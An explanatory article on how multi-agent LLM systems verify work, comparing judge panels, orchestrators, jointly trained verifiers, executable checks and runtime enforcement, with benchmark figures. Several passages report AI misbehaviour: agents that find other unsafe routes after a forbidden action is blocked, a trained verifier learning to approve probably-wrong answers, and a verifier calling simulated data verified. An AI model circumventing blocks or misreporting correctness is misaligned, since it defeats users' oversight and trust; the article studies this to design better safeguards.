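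They suggest that the system could stop extracting lemmas from reviews, or label each lemma with the argument it was meant to refute. It could also mark everything derived from a rejected attempt as provisional, since it already stored the necessary links. These precautions also apply to any review loop that feeds comments back to an author. A comment such as "the room would then cost 400 euros" may describe a mistake, and a later agent that sees only this sentence could take 400 euros for the actual price.

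### Panels of different models

A panel is useful only to the extent that its members make independent errors, and mixing models doesn't guarantee that. Patel and colleagues measured little correlation between the errors of models from different companies, but Hossain and colleagues measured considerable correlation among those of three frontier models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a larger mixed panel of nine models from seven families. The models answered questions about the relation between two sentences, such as whether one implies the other. One hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli counted the majority's answer as correct.

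| Question set | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.48 |

On two of the three sets, the best judge clearly beat its panel. On MNLI, five judges provided about 90% of the independence of all nine. More sophisticated ways of combining votes, including giving more weight to better judges, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through correlated errors.

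A panel can still be useful, mainly because it protects against choosing a poor judge. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, and a developer without labelled examples could not have known which to choose. The average judge on MNLI was right about 67.5% of the time, so the panel beat a judge picked at random by about 4.5 percentage points. If a developer has enough labelled cases to find the best judge for the task, that judge alone may be both cheaper and better.

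The questions also differ from what a verifier checks in an agent team. Many are so ambiguous that people disagree, and a judge that sides with a reasonable minority is marked wrong. Results could be better on clearer tasks, although Kohli found an effective number of only 2.0 when the panel compared pairs of answers from RewardBench, where it was about 93% accurate.

How the votes divide can be more useful than their total. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI questions and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. On the other 681, the majority was right only about 63% of the time, and these questions accounted for about 90% of the panel's errors. Unanimity is a good sign here, but it is far weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges would be.

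*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) builds on this measure and argues that an average figure for independence doesn't show where another vote could change the result. In a panel of nine, one changed vote reverses a five-to-four split but not a unanimous verdict. It therefore makes sense to use the most expensive check on close votes. The paper describes an existing system by Akinfaderin and Diallo that does this by calling a logical reasoning program when five models split three to two. Such a rule saves money but can't catch unanimous mistakes, such as the 29 in Kohli's test. If every verifier received the same incomplete subtask, the panel would be most likely to agree in the cases where it needed help. A developer should therefore also send a random sample of unanimous verdicts to the stronger check.

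### Debate, orchestrators and the spread of errors

Agents can read one another's answers and argue instead of voting separately, or an orchestrator can collect and check the workers' results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the Google research that Kahn described in Fortune, compares these organisations. It covers 260 combinations of model, organisation and benchmark, with nine models up to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the organisations had the same tools and roughly the same total budget for reasoning.

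The study is often easiest to quote for its "error amplification" factors, which range from 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator to 17.2 for independent workers. These numbers look as if one kind of team makes 17 times as many errors as a single agent, but the success rates show nothing of the sort:

| Organisation | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Published amplification factor | Failed tasks relative to a single agent |
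|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent workers | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Debate | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Orchestrator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Orchestrator and direct messages between workers | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The last column is calculated from the average success rates. Kim and colleagues themselves report that failed tasks increased by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. They define the larger factor as the extra computation caused by coordination failures, which they estimate from the text of the runs. The larger factor is hard to interpret for the independent workers, which have the highest value even though they never communicate and, by the study's count, have no coordination failures. It also didn't significantly predict success on its own in the statistical model.

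The system joined the independent workers' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so these workers aren't a panel of verifiers either. Their poor result shows that several unchecked opinions can be worse than one, but it is little evidence of how a panel that votes would perform.

Counts of specific errors suggest that an orchestrator catches some of them. "Context omission" means that an agent fails to use something established earlier, such as a constraint. Its rate was 24.1% for independent workers, 11.2% in debate and 8.3% with an orchestrator, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% at baseline. Contradictions also became less common. On average, though, a team with an orchestrator solved no more tasks than a single agent. The checks used up turns that the single agent could spend on the task.

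The exchange was worthwhile for some tasks but not others. In financial analysis, where workers could study different documents in parallel, an orchestrator raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. In PlanCraft, where an agent crafts Minecraft objects through steps that each depend on the last, it lowered success from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and finish in three turns. The team assigned the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although looking up a recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

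Extra agents also tended to hurt performance on tasks that a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the time. This was one of the study's more robust findings. Newer models will pass that threshold on more tasks, so if it still holds, fewer tasks now benefit from a team.

Mixing models made little difference in debate and lowered the scores of teams with an orchestrator. Among 13 mixed teams on a web research benchmark, those with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed debates gained 2 points, which Kim and colleagues attribute largely to the stronger model.

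*From Spark to Fire* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about orchestrators. It models a false claim like an infection and finds that it spreads quickly in teams with a central hub and more slowly in decentralised ones. In the early stage, an error grows if

βρ(A) > δ

where β is the rate at which an agent adopts an error from another, δ is the rate at which agents correct it, and ρ(A) is a number that grows with the connections in the team. For an orchestrator with four workers, ρ(A) is 2. For five agents who all read one another's messages, it is 4. Connections alone would therefore make the error spread faster in the second team. If it spreads more slowly in practice, the agents there must adopt errors less readily or correct them more often, perhaps because they hear several opinions.

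The two studies are compatible, because an orchestrator both filters and distributes information. It can stop a worker's false claim by rejecting it, but if it accepts the claim, it can pass it to every other worker in the next round, and they have no other source to compare it with. In the Lisbon example, an orchestrator that misreads the cancellation rule would mislead all three booking agents. Central control helps only as much as the orchestrator checks well, so a team that depends on an orchestrator needs its best verifier there.

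Debate lacks this single point of failure, but it can fail in other ways. Early agreement was one of the most common failures in the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, and a correct minority can easily give in to the majority. On average, Kim and colleagues' debates solved about one percentage point more tasks than a single agent but took 3.6 times as many turns. A gain that small hardly justifies the extra turns.

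### Training the verifier together with the solver

Most reviewers are ordinary language models with a prompt, but they can also be trained for the job. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained whole teams by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that lead to a reward. In the mathematics experiments, a solver writes a solution and a verifier replies "approve" or "reject". After a rejection the solver tries again, with at most two rounds in total.

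The reward depends only on the team's final answer. If it matches the known answer, every step of the solver and the verifier in that run receives 1, and otherwise 0. A small penalty applies to outputs in an invalid form. The verifier receives no separate reward for a correct verdict:

| First answer | Verdict | What happens next | Reward for the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Approve | The run ends | 1 |
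| Correct | Reject | The solver keeps its answer | 1 |
| Correct | Reject | The solver changes to a wrong answer | 0 |
| Wrong | Approve | The run ends | 0 |
| Wrong | Reject | The solver repairs the answer | 1 |
| Wrong | Reject | The solver fails again | 0 |

The verifier therefore gets no reward for correctly rejecting an answer that the solver can't repair, and no penalty for wrongly rejecting a correct answer that the solver keeps. This trains the verifier to predict when another attempt is likely to help, which is not quite the same as judging whether an answer is correct.

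Suppose the verifier estimates that an answer is correct with probability q. After a rejection, the solver repairs a wrong answer with probability r and spoils a correct one with probability b. Approval earns q on average, and rejection earns q(1 − b) + (1 − q)r. If the system scores the solver's last answer whatever the final verdict, rejection pays only when

q < r / (r + b)

With r = 0.20 and b = 0.05, the verifier should reject any answer that is less than 80% likely to be correct. On a very hard problem with r = 0.02, the threshold falls to about 29%, so the verifier should approve some answers that are probably wrong. This makes sense for the team's score, because another attempt would do more harm than good. But if users read "approve" as a sign that the answer is correct, the training encourages false acceptances.

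Feng and colleagues' own contribution concerns the stability of training. A common method, GRPO, runs the team several times on the same problem and compares each reward R with the group's average μ and spread σ:

(R − μ) / σ

If two of eight attempts succeed, the successful ones get a value of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training strengthens outputs with positive values and weakens those with negative values. But some agents in a team act more often than others, and an agent called mainly in difficult runs has fewer successes than average, so comparing it with the overall average distorts its updates. Dr. MAS calculates the average and spread separately for each agent, using only the steps in which that agent acts.

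The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. "Shared" means that one set of model weights plays both roles, and "separate" means that each role has its own:

| Model | One trained agent | Team with ordinary GRPO | Team with Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, shared | 55.9% | 56.8% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, separate | 55.9% | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, shared | 56.6% | 57.8% | 62.3% |
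| Qwen3-8B, separate | 56.6% | 58.1% | 60.7% |

The teams trained with Dr. MAS beat the single agent by 3 to 6 percentage points, while those trained with ordinary GRPO beat it by less than 2. Giving the solver and verifier separate weights helped the smaller model but not the larger one, so a verifier doesn't always need to be a different model from the solver. Unlike the single agent, the teams could also try again. Comparing them with a solver that always makes a second attempt would show how much the verifier's judgement added.

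The paper's headline gains over ordinary GRPO are 5.6% for mathematics and 15.2% for online search in relative terms, or about 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points. Most of the search gain comes from one configuration in which ordinary training had gone badly wrong.

Joint training can turn a verifier into one that always approves, as happened in the search team. There, the verifier decides whether the evidence is sufficient, and the search agent acts only if the verifier finds it insufficient. Under ordinary GRPO with three separate 7-billion-parameter models, the team learned to stop calling the search agent altogether. Its accuracy was 28.0%, compared with 42.1% for a single trained agent. Dr. MAS avoided this collapse and reached 43.8%.

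A trained verifier may also be the best component to spend money on. When Feng and colleagues kept a 7-billion-parameter model as the verifier and used 3-billion-parameter models for searching and answering, performance stayed nearly the same and the cost fell by 41.8%. In Kim and colleagues' tests of mixed teams, strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator. The two results come from different tasks, and only one of the systems was trained, so developers would have to test which result applies to their own system.

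Feng and colleagues evaluate their teams by the accuracy of final answers. They don't report how often the trained verifier approved a wrong solution or rejected a correct one, and accuracy can rise without any improvement in either rate if the solver gets better. Because the problems have known answers, a program could easily measure both rates before and after training by comparing each verdict with the correctness of the solution it judged. The same comparison could supply a separate reward for accurate verdicts, which would train the verifier to approve a solution only when it is correct, as users expect.

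## Turning constraints into checks that can be run

Training can make a model a better judge, but its verdict is still a matter of judgment. For some constraints, a program can decide instead. If a report may contain at most 300 words, a program can count them, and the result doesn't depend on how confidently the worker describes the report. In most agent systems, though, a language model writes the check, so its mistakes can end up in the check instead of the verdict.

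### From a request to a set of checks

Suppose a user gives a team a folder with 60 invoices and writes: "Report the total we paid each supplier, in at most 300 words. Don't change the invoices. Make the report easy to read." The team could turn this into checks as follows:

1. A model lists the constraints and keeps the user's exact words next to each one, so that others can compare the two.
2. It decides for each constraint whether a program could distinguish a result that meets it from one that breaks it.
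3. It writes the checks before the worker starts, because checks written afterwards tend to fit whatever the worker produced.
4. Ordinary software runs the checks on the report and on the folder.
5. The software sends every failure back to the worker with the details, and runs all the checks again after each revision.

| Constraint | Possible check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| At most 300 words | Count the words | Text inside an image |
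| Correct total for each supplier | Add up the invoices and compare | An invoice that the checking program also misreads |
| Invoices unchanged | Compare each file with a copy made before the run | A change that an agent later reversed |
| Easy to read | No sentence over 25 words, one table row per supplier | Short sentences that make no sense |

The check on the totals repeats the hardest part of the task, so it may go wrong in the same places. If the company also has payment records, comparing the report with those would be better, because they don't depend on anyone reading the invoices correctly.

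The constraint "easy to read" is hard to test. The rules in the table are proxies, and a good report could fail them because of one long sentence. They can serve as warnings, but a reviewer or the user should make the judgement. The final record should also list this constraint as untested, since a user who sees "all checks passed" will assume that all four constraints were tested.

A specific failure message helps the worker more than a plain rejection. Examples are "The report has 342 words" and "The report gives 4,210 euros for this supplier, but the invoices add up to 4,120". The software has to repeat every check after a revision because fixing one problem can cause another. For example, a worker might delete a supplier while cutting 42 words to meet the limit.

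Developers can test the checks too. If they remove a supplier from a correct report and the report still passes, the check on the totals is faulty. If the correct report fails, at least one check is too strict.

### How VeriMAP writes checks while it plans

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe VeriMAP, a system whose planner writes the checks together with the plan. In their main experiment, the planner is GPT-4.1, and a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, does the rest. A run goes like this:

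1. The planner divides the task into subtasks and records which ones need the results of others. It gives every input and output a fixed name and format.
2. For each subtask, it writes several verification functions. Some are short Python programs. Others are instructions for a model to judge something that code can't test.
3. An executor carries out one subtask. It sees its instructions and the earlier results it needs, but not the user's request.
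4. A verifier applies all the functions, and the subtask passes only if every one of them succeeds. A failed program returns its error message, and a failed model check returns an explanation.
5. A coordinator lets the executor try up to three times. If every attempt fails, the planner writes a new plan using the record of the failure, and the work starts again from the beginning. After five rounds, the system reports that it has failed.

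Fixed names should prevent losses like the missing field name in AppSciAgent. But the executor doesn't receive the request, so the planner has to put every constraint into an instruction or a check. If the planner leaves one out, no later agent can detect the omission.

Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with single agents that had the same tools, and with two other teams. One team followed a plan without any checks. The other had a general verifier, a model that compared each result with the subtask's instructions. The table shows the share of tasks solved:

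| Benchmark | Single GPT-4.1 agent | Plan without checks | Plan with general verifier | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news articles) | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 90.2% | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.8% | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

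VeriMAP did best on all five datasets. It led the general verifier by about 12 percentage points on the harder programs in BigCodeBench-Hard and on competition mathematics, but by only 0.6 points on the news questions in MultiHopRAG. This pattern matches the kinds of checks the planner wrote. The verifier ran about 14 Python checks and 2 model checks per task on BigCodeBench-Hard. On MultiHopRAG, it ran about 7 model checks per task and only one Python check for every four tasks.

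VeriMAP's results are less impressive against a single GPT-4.1 agent. It led by 0.4 points in competition mathematics and by three tasks out of 74 on BigCodeBench-Hard. It also generally cost more, though only by about a tenth of a cent per task.

Other planners gave mixed results. With OpenAI's o3 as the planner, VeriMAP solved 68.4% of the competition problems, compared with 58.6% for o3 alone. With Claude Sonnet 4, it answered 64.6% of the news questions correctly, compared with 79.0% for the team with the general verifier and 84.4% for Claude alone. Planning and checks can therefore lower accuracy when the model already handles the task well and code can't check whether the answer is right. All these models are now old, and a stronger single agent would leave less room for improvement.

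### What VeriMAP's checks caught

Xu and colleagues also counted the verifiers' errors, which few studies of agent teams do. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the general verifier approved a wrong program in 71.6% of tasks. Its team failed the same share of tasks, so the verifier apparently caught no wrong programs. VeriMAP's checks approved a wrong program in 23.0% of tasks but also rejected a correct one in 21.6%, which the general verifier never did.

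Some of these false rejections happen because every check must pass, so each added check is another chance to reject correct work. If 17 checks each wrongly fail a correct program 1% of the time and their errors are independent, together they will reject about 16% of correct programs.

The checks helped much less in competition mathematics, where VeriMAP approved a wrong answer in 55.4% of tasks, compared with 65.4% for the general verifier. Python code can check that an answer is a number or that a calculation is right, but these problems often have no simple test for the final answer.

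One published case shows a check that did work. The problem asks for a value of x for which this equation has no solution, whatever the value of a:

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

Solving for a gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, and both teams first proposed both values. But at x = −2 the numerator is also zero, and the original equation becomes 0 = 0, which is true for every a, so only x = 2 is correct. The general verifier received only the fraction and approved both values. VeriMAP's plan had passed the original equation to this step, and a Python check on the resulting expressions failed, after which the executor corrected its answer. The check required both Python and the original equation, so the better handoff partly explains the correction.

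Failed checks also gave VeriMAP more attempts. On BigCodeBench-Hard it averaged 1.85 rounds of planning, while the team with the general verifier averaged 1.07 because its verifier rarely reported a failure. When Xu and colleagues allowed only one round, VeriMAP solved 31.1% of the tasks and the other team 28.4%, a difference of two tasks. Most of the gain therefore came from replanning after a failure. Comparing VeriMAP with a team that replanned equally often without seeing the error messages would show how much those messages help.

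### Contracts between agents

*Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) describes a system that designs a new team of agents for each task and gives every agent a contract. The contract defines the agent's inputs, the outputs it must return and how a verifier will check those outputs. An output that fails the check doesn't reach the next agent.

In their example, the team must write a function that returns "true" if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. One agent analyses the description, another chooses a method, a third writes the code and a fourth audits it. The coder's contract requires the function's exact name and inputs, the original description word for word, and explicit handling of every special case, such as an empty list.

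A program could meet all these requirements and still treat two numbers whose difference exactly equals the threshold as too close. The contract ensures that the next agent can use the code, but only a test with such a pair would reveal this error.

Meta-Agent also checks the agents before they start work. A program confirms that each new agent runs and has the required inputs and outputs. A model then simulates the agent's behaviour on sample inputs and judges whether that behaviour fits the contract. Unlike the program's check, the simulation is a prediction, so it has the weaknesses of any model's judgement.

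The system responds to a failed check according to where the error seems to have started:

- If the agent received correct inputs and made a mistake, it tries again with the verifier's comments.
- If an earlier agent supplied a wrong input, that agent repeats its work first.
- If the plan itself is wrong, for example because a contract asks for the wrong output, the system rebuilds the affected part of the team.

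VeriMAP lacks the middle option. It retries the failing subtask and, if that doesn't help, starts again with a new plan. Meta-Agent's method saves work if the diagnosis is right. In the invoice example, suppose the agent that adds up the invoices reports a wrong total, and the check fails only after another agent has written the report. If the system attributes the error to the second agent, that agent will keep rewriting the report with the same wrong total until the system runs out of attempts.

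### Requiring evidence for an answer

A system can require evidence for an answer even when nobody can write a test for it because the correct answer isn't known yet, as in a search through many documents. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) applies this rule in MARS, a system that tries to repair failed runs. MARS returns to an earlier step, adds advice about the suspected mistake and lets the agents continue for a few steps. It repeats this from different points and spends more effort on the attempts that look promising.

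A language model judge scores each attempt from 0 to 1. It may give a 1 only if it finds no failure, a tool's output supports the answer, and it reaches the same answer from that output alone. The prompt tells the judge to quote the exact supporting text. An answer without such support can score at most 0.3, and an answer that differs from the one the judge derived at most 0.5. The judge must also check the unit and scale, because a table in thousands may contain "17" where the answer is 17,000.

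This rule would have caught the AG2 run in which the agent invented a price for the fish. It helps less when the source itself is wrong. The judge is also a model, so it could misquote the tool's output or repeat the worker's mistake when it redoes the derivation. A program could at least search the log for each quotation and reject any it doesn't find.

MARS also does not always enforce this rule. If no attempt scores 1 within 75 iterations, it returns the one with the highest score. The user can therefore receive an answer that lacks the evidence the judge requires, much as PRIME could return an answer that its verifier had rejected.

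A centrally managed team using GPT-5.4 mini solved 35.8% of the web and file tasks in GAIA. After repair by MARS, it solved 60.0%, compared with 52.1% for the best alternative method. In a smaller test with another model, Lu and Zhang removed the list of MAST failure modes from the judge's prompt, and the share of tasks solved fell from 30.3% to 25.8%. The drop was three tasks out of 66, and repeated runs of the full system differed by two. They didn't test the system without the evidence rule, so the rule's contribution is unknown.

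They also applied MARS only to runs that had already failed, which they identified from the correct answers. A deployed system wouldn't have those answers, so it would have to check the successful runs too and might spoil some by "repairing" them. Repairs also use a lot of tokens, between half a million and four million per failed run, depending on the model and the team.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) goes further by running its own tests on finished work. It extracts the claims the work must satisfy, turns them into specific obligations, tests them and keeps the evidence. The result also lists whatever it couldn't settle, which would include "easy to read". On 445 runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, it was more accurate than the best of the compared systems that rely only on a model's judgement.

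In one of these cases, the benchmark had counted as correct a program that violated a condition stated in the task. The verifier produced a counterexample, an input on which anyone can run the program and see it fail. A counterexample is much easier to trust than a low score because nobody has to believe the model that found it. The case also shows that a benchmark's human-written tests can miss an explicit constraint.

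### How a check itself goes wrong

If a model misreads a constraint, the check it writes will be wrong. The invoices might list each amount before and after tax, and "the total we paid" means the amount after tax. If the model uses the amount before tax, the check will reject a correct report, and a worker that follows the failure message will replace the right number with a wrong one. A reviewer with the same misunderstanding might have let the correct report through, but the worker cannot pass a mandatory check without introducing the error.

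*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, identifies translating ordinary language into formal rules as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations into PDDL had the right meaning. PDDL is a formal language for describing planning problems, including what each action requires and changes. Models usually get the grammar right, so a wrong specification runs without raising an error and gives false assurance.

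The problem is probably smaller for everyday checks than those percentages suggest, because models are trained on far more Python than PDDL and counting words is easier to specify than a whole planning problem. But the same kind of error occurs in any language, and a check for the wrong rule doesn't help even if its code is correct. Before the work starts, the system could show the user each constraint with a plain description of its check and one example that it would reject. A user who read "Fails if a supplier's total differs from the sum before tax" could catch the tax error in a few seconds.

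A check can also repeat the worker's mistake. An agent adding up the invoices might miss that one is a credit note, which reduces the amount owed, and count it as a payment. If it also writes the test, it will probably make the same error there, and the two wrong totals will match. Having a different agent write the test helps only if that agent works from different information. In VeriMAP, the planner writes both the executor's instructions and the checks, so one misreading can affect both. In Meta-Agent's example, all the later agents depend on the first agent's analysis of the description.

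Checks are safer when the agent that writes them works from the user's words, without seeing the plan or the solution. The correlated errors among model judges suggest that different models can still misread the same sentence in the same way, so an example supplied by the user is better still.

Finally, the finished output can violate a constraint even when every subtask passes its checks. Suppose one agent calculates the total for each supplier and another writes the report. One check confirms that the totals are right, and another confirms that the report has at most 300 words. If the writer leaves out the five smallest suppliers to stay within the limit, both agents pass, but the user doesn't get every supplier's total. VeriMAP could miss this error because it applies only the checks that its planner attached to each subtask. Like a limit on total spending, a constraint on the finished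 report needs a check on the finished report, even if an earlier check covered the same numbers.

### Blocking forbidden actions and the verifier tax

Some checks run before an agent acts. If the user has forbidden changes to the invoices, the system can refuse any command that would write to the invoice folder. Dantas and colleagues consider this approach, called runtime enforcement, the most mature way to enforce rules on agents. In one study they cite, it reduced household agents' unsafe actions by 65%.

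But stopping unsafe actions doesn't get the task done. The survey describes a study on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, in which enforcement blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes to the goal. Dantas and colleagues call this cost the verifier tax. The appropriate measure is the safe success rate:

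safe success rate = tasks completed correctly with no rule broken / all tasks

A high blocking rate can coexist with a low safe success rate for two reasons. First, an agent may attempt many unsafe actions in one run. If it attempts ten and the system catches each with a probability of 94%, independently of the others, the system catches all ten only 54% of the time. An agent that responds to every refusal with another forbidden attempt will therefore often get one through. Second, an agent may give up or carry on without a step that the task needs, which leaves the run safe but unsuccessful.

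The 5% alone doesn't show how much the blocking lowered success, because agents that were bad at these tasks would score low without it too. Measuring its effect requires the safe success rate of the same agents with and without enforcement. Dantas and colleagues note that the finding comes from a single study and needs replication. They rate the certainty of the evidence as "very low" for seven of their nine main claims, so these numbers could change considerably.

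The remedy is probably to give the agent a permitted way forward. Suppose the user has written "ask me before you send any email", and the system responds to an attempted email with "action denied". The agent might try another mail program, or put the text in a calendar invitation, which the rule doesn't mention. The response "Ask the user for approval, and keep the draft until then" would tell the agent what it can do instead. Sun and colleagues' handoffs similarly included what the agent may do in the meantime. The system should also block the effect, in this case any message leaving the computer, and not just the usual command for it.

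### When to check

A system can check a plan before the run, each result as it passes between agents, each action before it takes effect, or the finished work. Earlier checks save more work but are based on less evidence. *MAS-Loop* (2026) compares judges given only a team's design with judges also given a record of its work. The design shows the roles, tools and connections but provides little evidence of how the team will behave. Judging from the record was more reliable but used about four times as many tokens.

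The argument for checking during the run is that errors tend to enter early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs, most of them attempts to answer research questions. The typical error entered after 18% of the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. If the only check had come at the end, the team would have done most of its work on a false basis.

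In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of these runs. In one run, a verifier noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Wang and colleagues then judged which controls would have had access to each error and could have acted on it. A run can count for several controls:

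| Control | Runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| Task contract fixed at the start | 67% |
| Comparing a belief with the actual state of the environment | 43% |
| Rule that stops a run without progress | 40% |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Tests | 21% |

Tests come last in this list largely because research questions rarely have any. For these questions, requiring a source and comparing agents' beliefs with the environment seem more useful than writing more tests. A contract fixed at the start would help in cases where a manager gave its team a garbled version of the question and the team solved the wrong problem.

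These percentages measure how often the controls could have helped, not how often they would have worked, because nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. A Claude model labelled the runs, and no human checked a sample of its labels. Every run had failed, so the study also gives no estimate of how often the same controls would have interrupted a successful run.

The errors in the 44 runs with incorrect verification (FM-3.3) had five origins. In 16 runs an agent had made a wrong decision, and in another 16 it had invented something. The rest came from six damaged handoffs, four misread observations and two faulty task descriptions. No single check covers all of these, since catching an invented fact means looking for its source, while catching a damaged handoff means comparing it with the user's request.

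Something or someone flagged a problem in 29 of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the orchestrator detected a loop and changed the next action, but kept the false information that had caused the loop. A failed check should therefore identify which stored result is wrong, so that the system can delete it and everything that depends on it.

Checking every intermediate step also adds chances to reject correct work. Partial work often has no clear standard, since a rough draft may be what the next agent needs.

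Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-ProVe*, tested whether checking intermediate work helps. They had six multi-agent systems each generate three versions of every step, and a verifier chose the best one to continue with. A step was either one agent's output or a full round of the team. They used competition mathematics and GAIA questions, and concluded that such checks don't consistently improve performance.

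Their table of results is a little more encouraging than that conclusion. Accuracy rose in 29 of 36 comparisons with a language model as the judge, in 22 with a reward model trained to score finished answers, and in 16 with a model trained to score single steps of mathematical reasoning. Picking one of the three versions at random would leave accuracy unchanged on average, so the judge's choices seem to have helped. But the tests were small, and many of the differences are within the variation between repeated runs.

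The best time to check depended on the system. In a team of debating agents, choosing after each agent's output raised accuracy on one set of mathematics problems from 74% to 81%, while choosing after each round lowered it to 73%. Another system, MaAS, gained more on GAIA from choosing after each round. In the slides for their paper, Venkataramani and colleagues add that the checks mainly made the system more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally, and rarely helped it solve problems it otherwise couldn't. One would expect this from a verifier that can only choose among the versions it receives. If all three omit the same constraint, it still has to pick one. An executable check could have rejected all three, so *MAS-ProVe* is weak evidence against the kind of handoff checks that VeriMAP uses.

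The final check should compare the finished result with the whole request and confirm that an agent produced it. Wang and colleagues found that a content filter had stopped the orchestrator in 26 of 58 Magentic-One runs. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Requiring a recorded approval before releasing any result would have blocked those answers.

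A correct check can also go out of date. In an example from Khan's *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds preparing the booking. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the old date, although every step was valid when it happened. The longer a model takes to write its output, the more time there is for such a change.

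The system can prevent this by checking, just before the booking, whether anything the agent read has changed since. If it has, the agent discards its draft and starts again. In Khan's tests, this increased token use by about 8% in one kind of task and by no measurable amount in the others. The alternative, locking the information so that nobody can change it while the agent works, needed up to 2.3 times as many tokens. A second check just before a payment or a booking is therefore worth the extra tokens, given the mistake it prevents.
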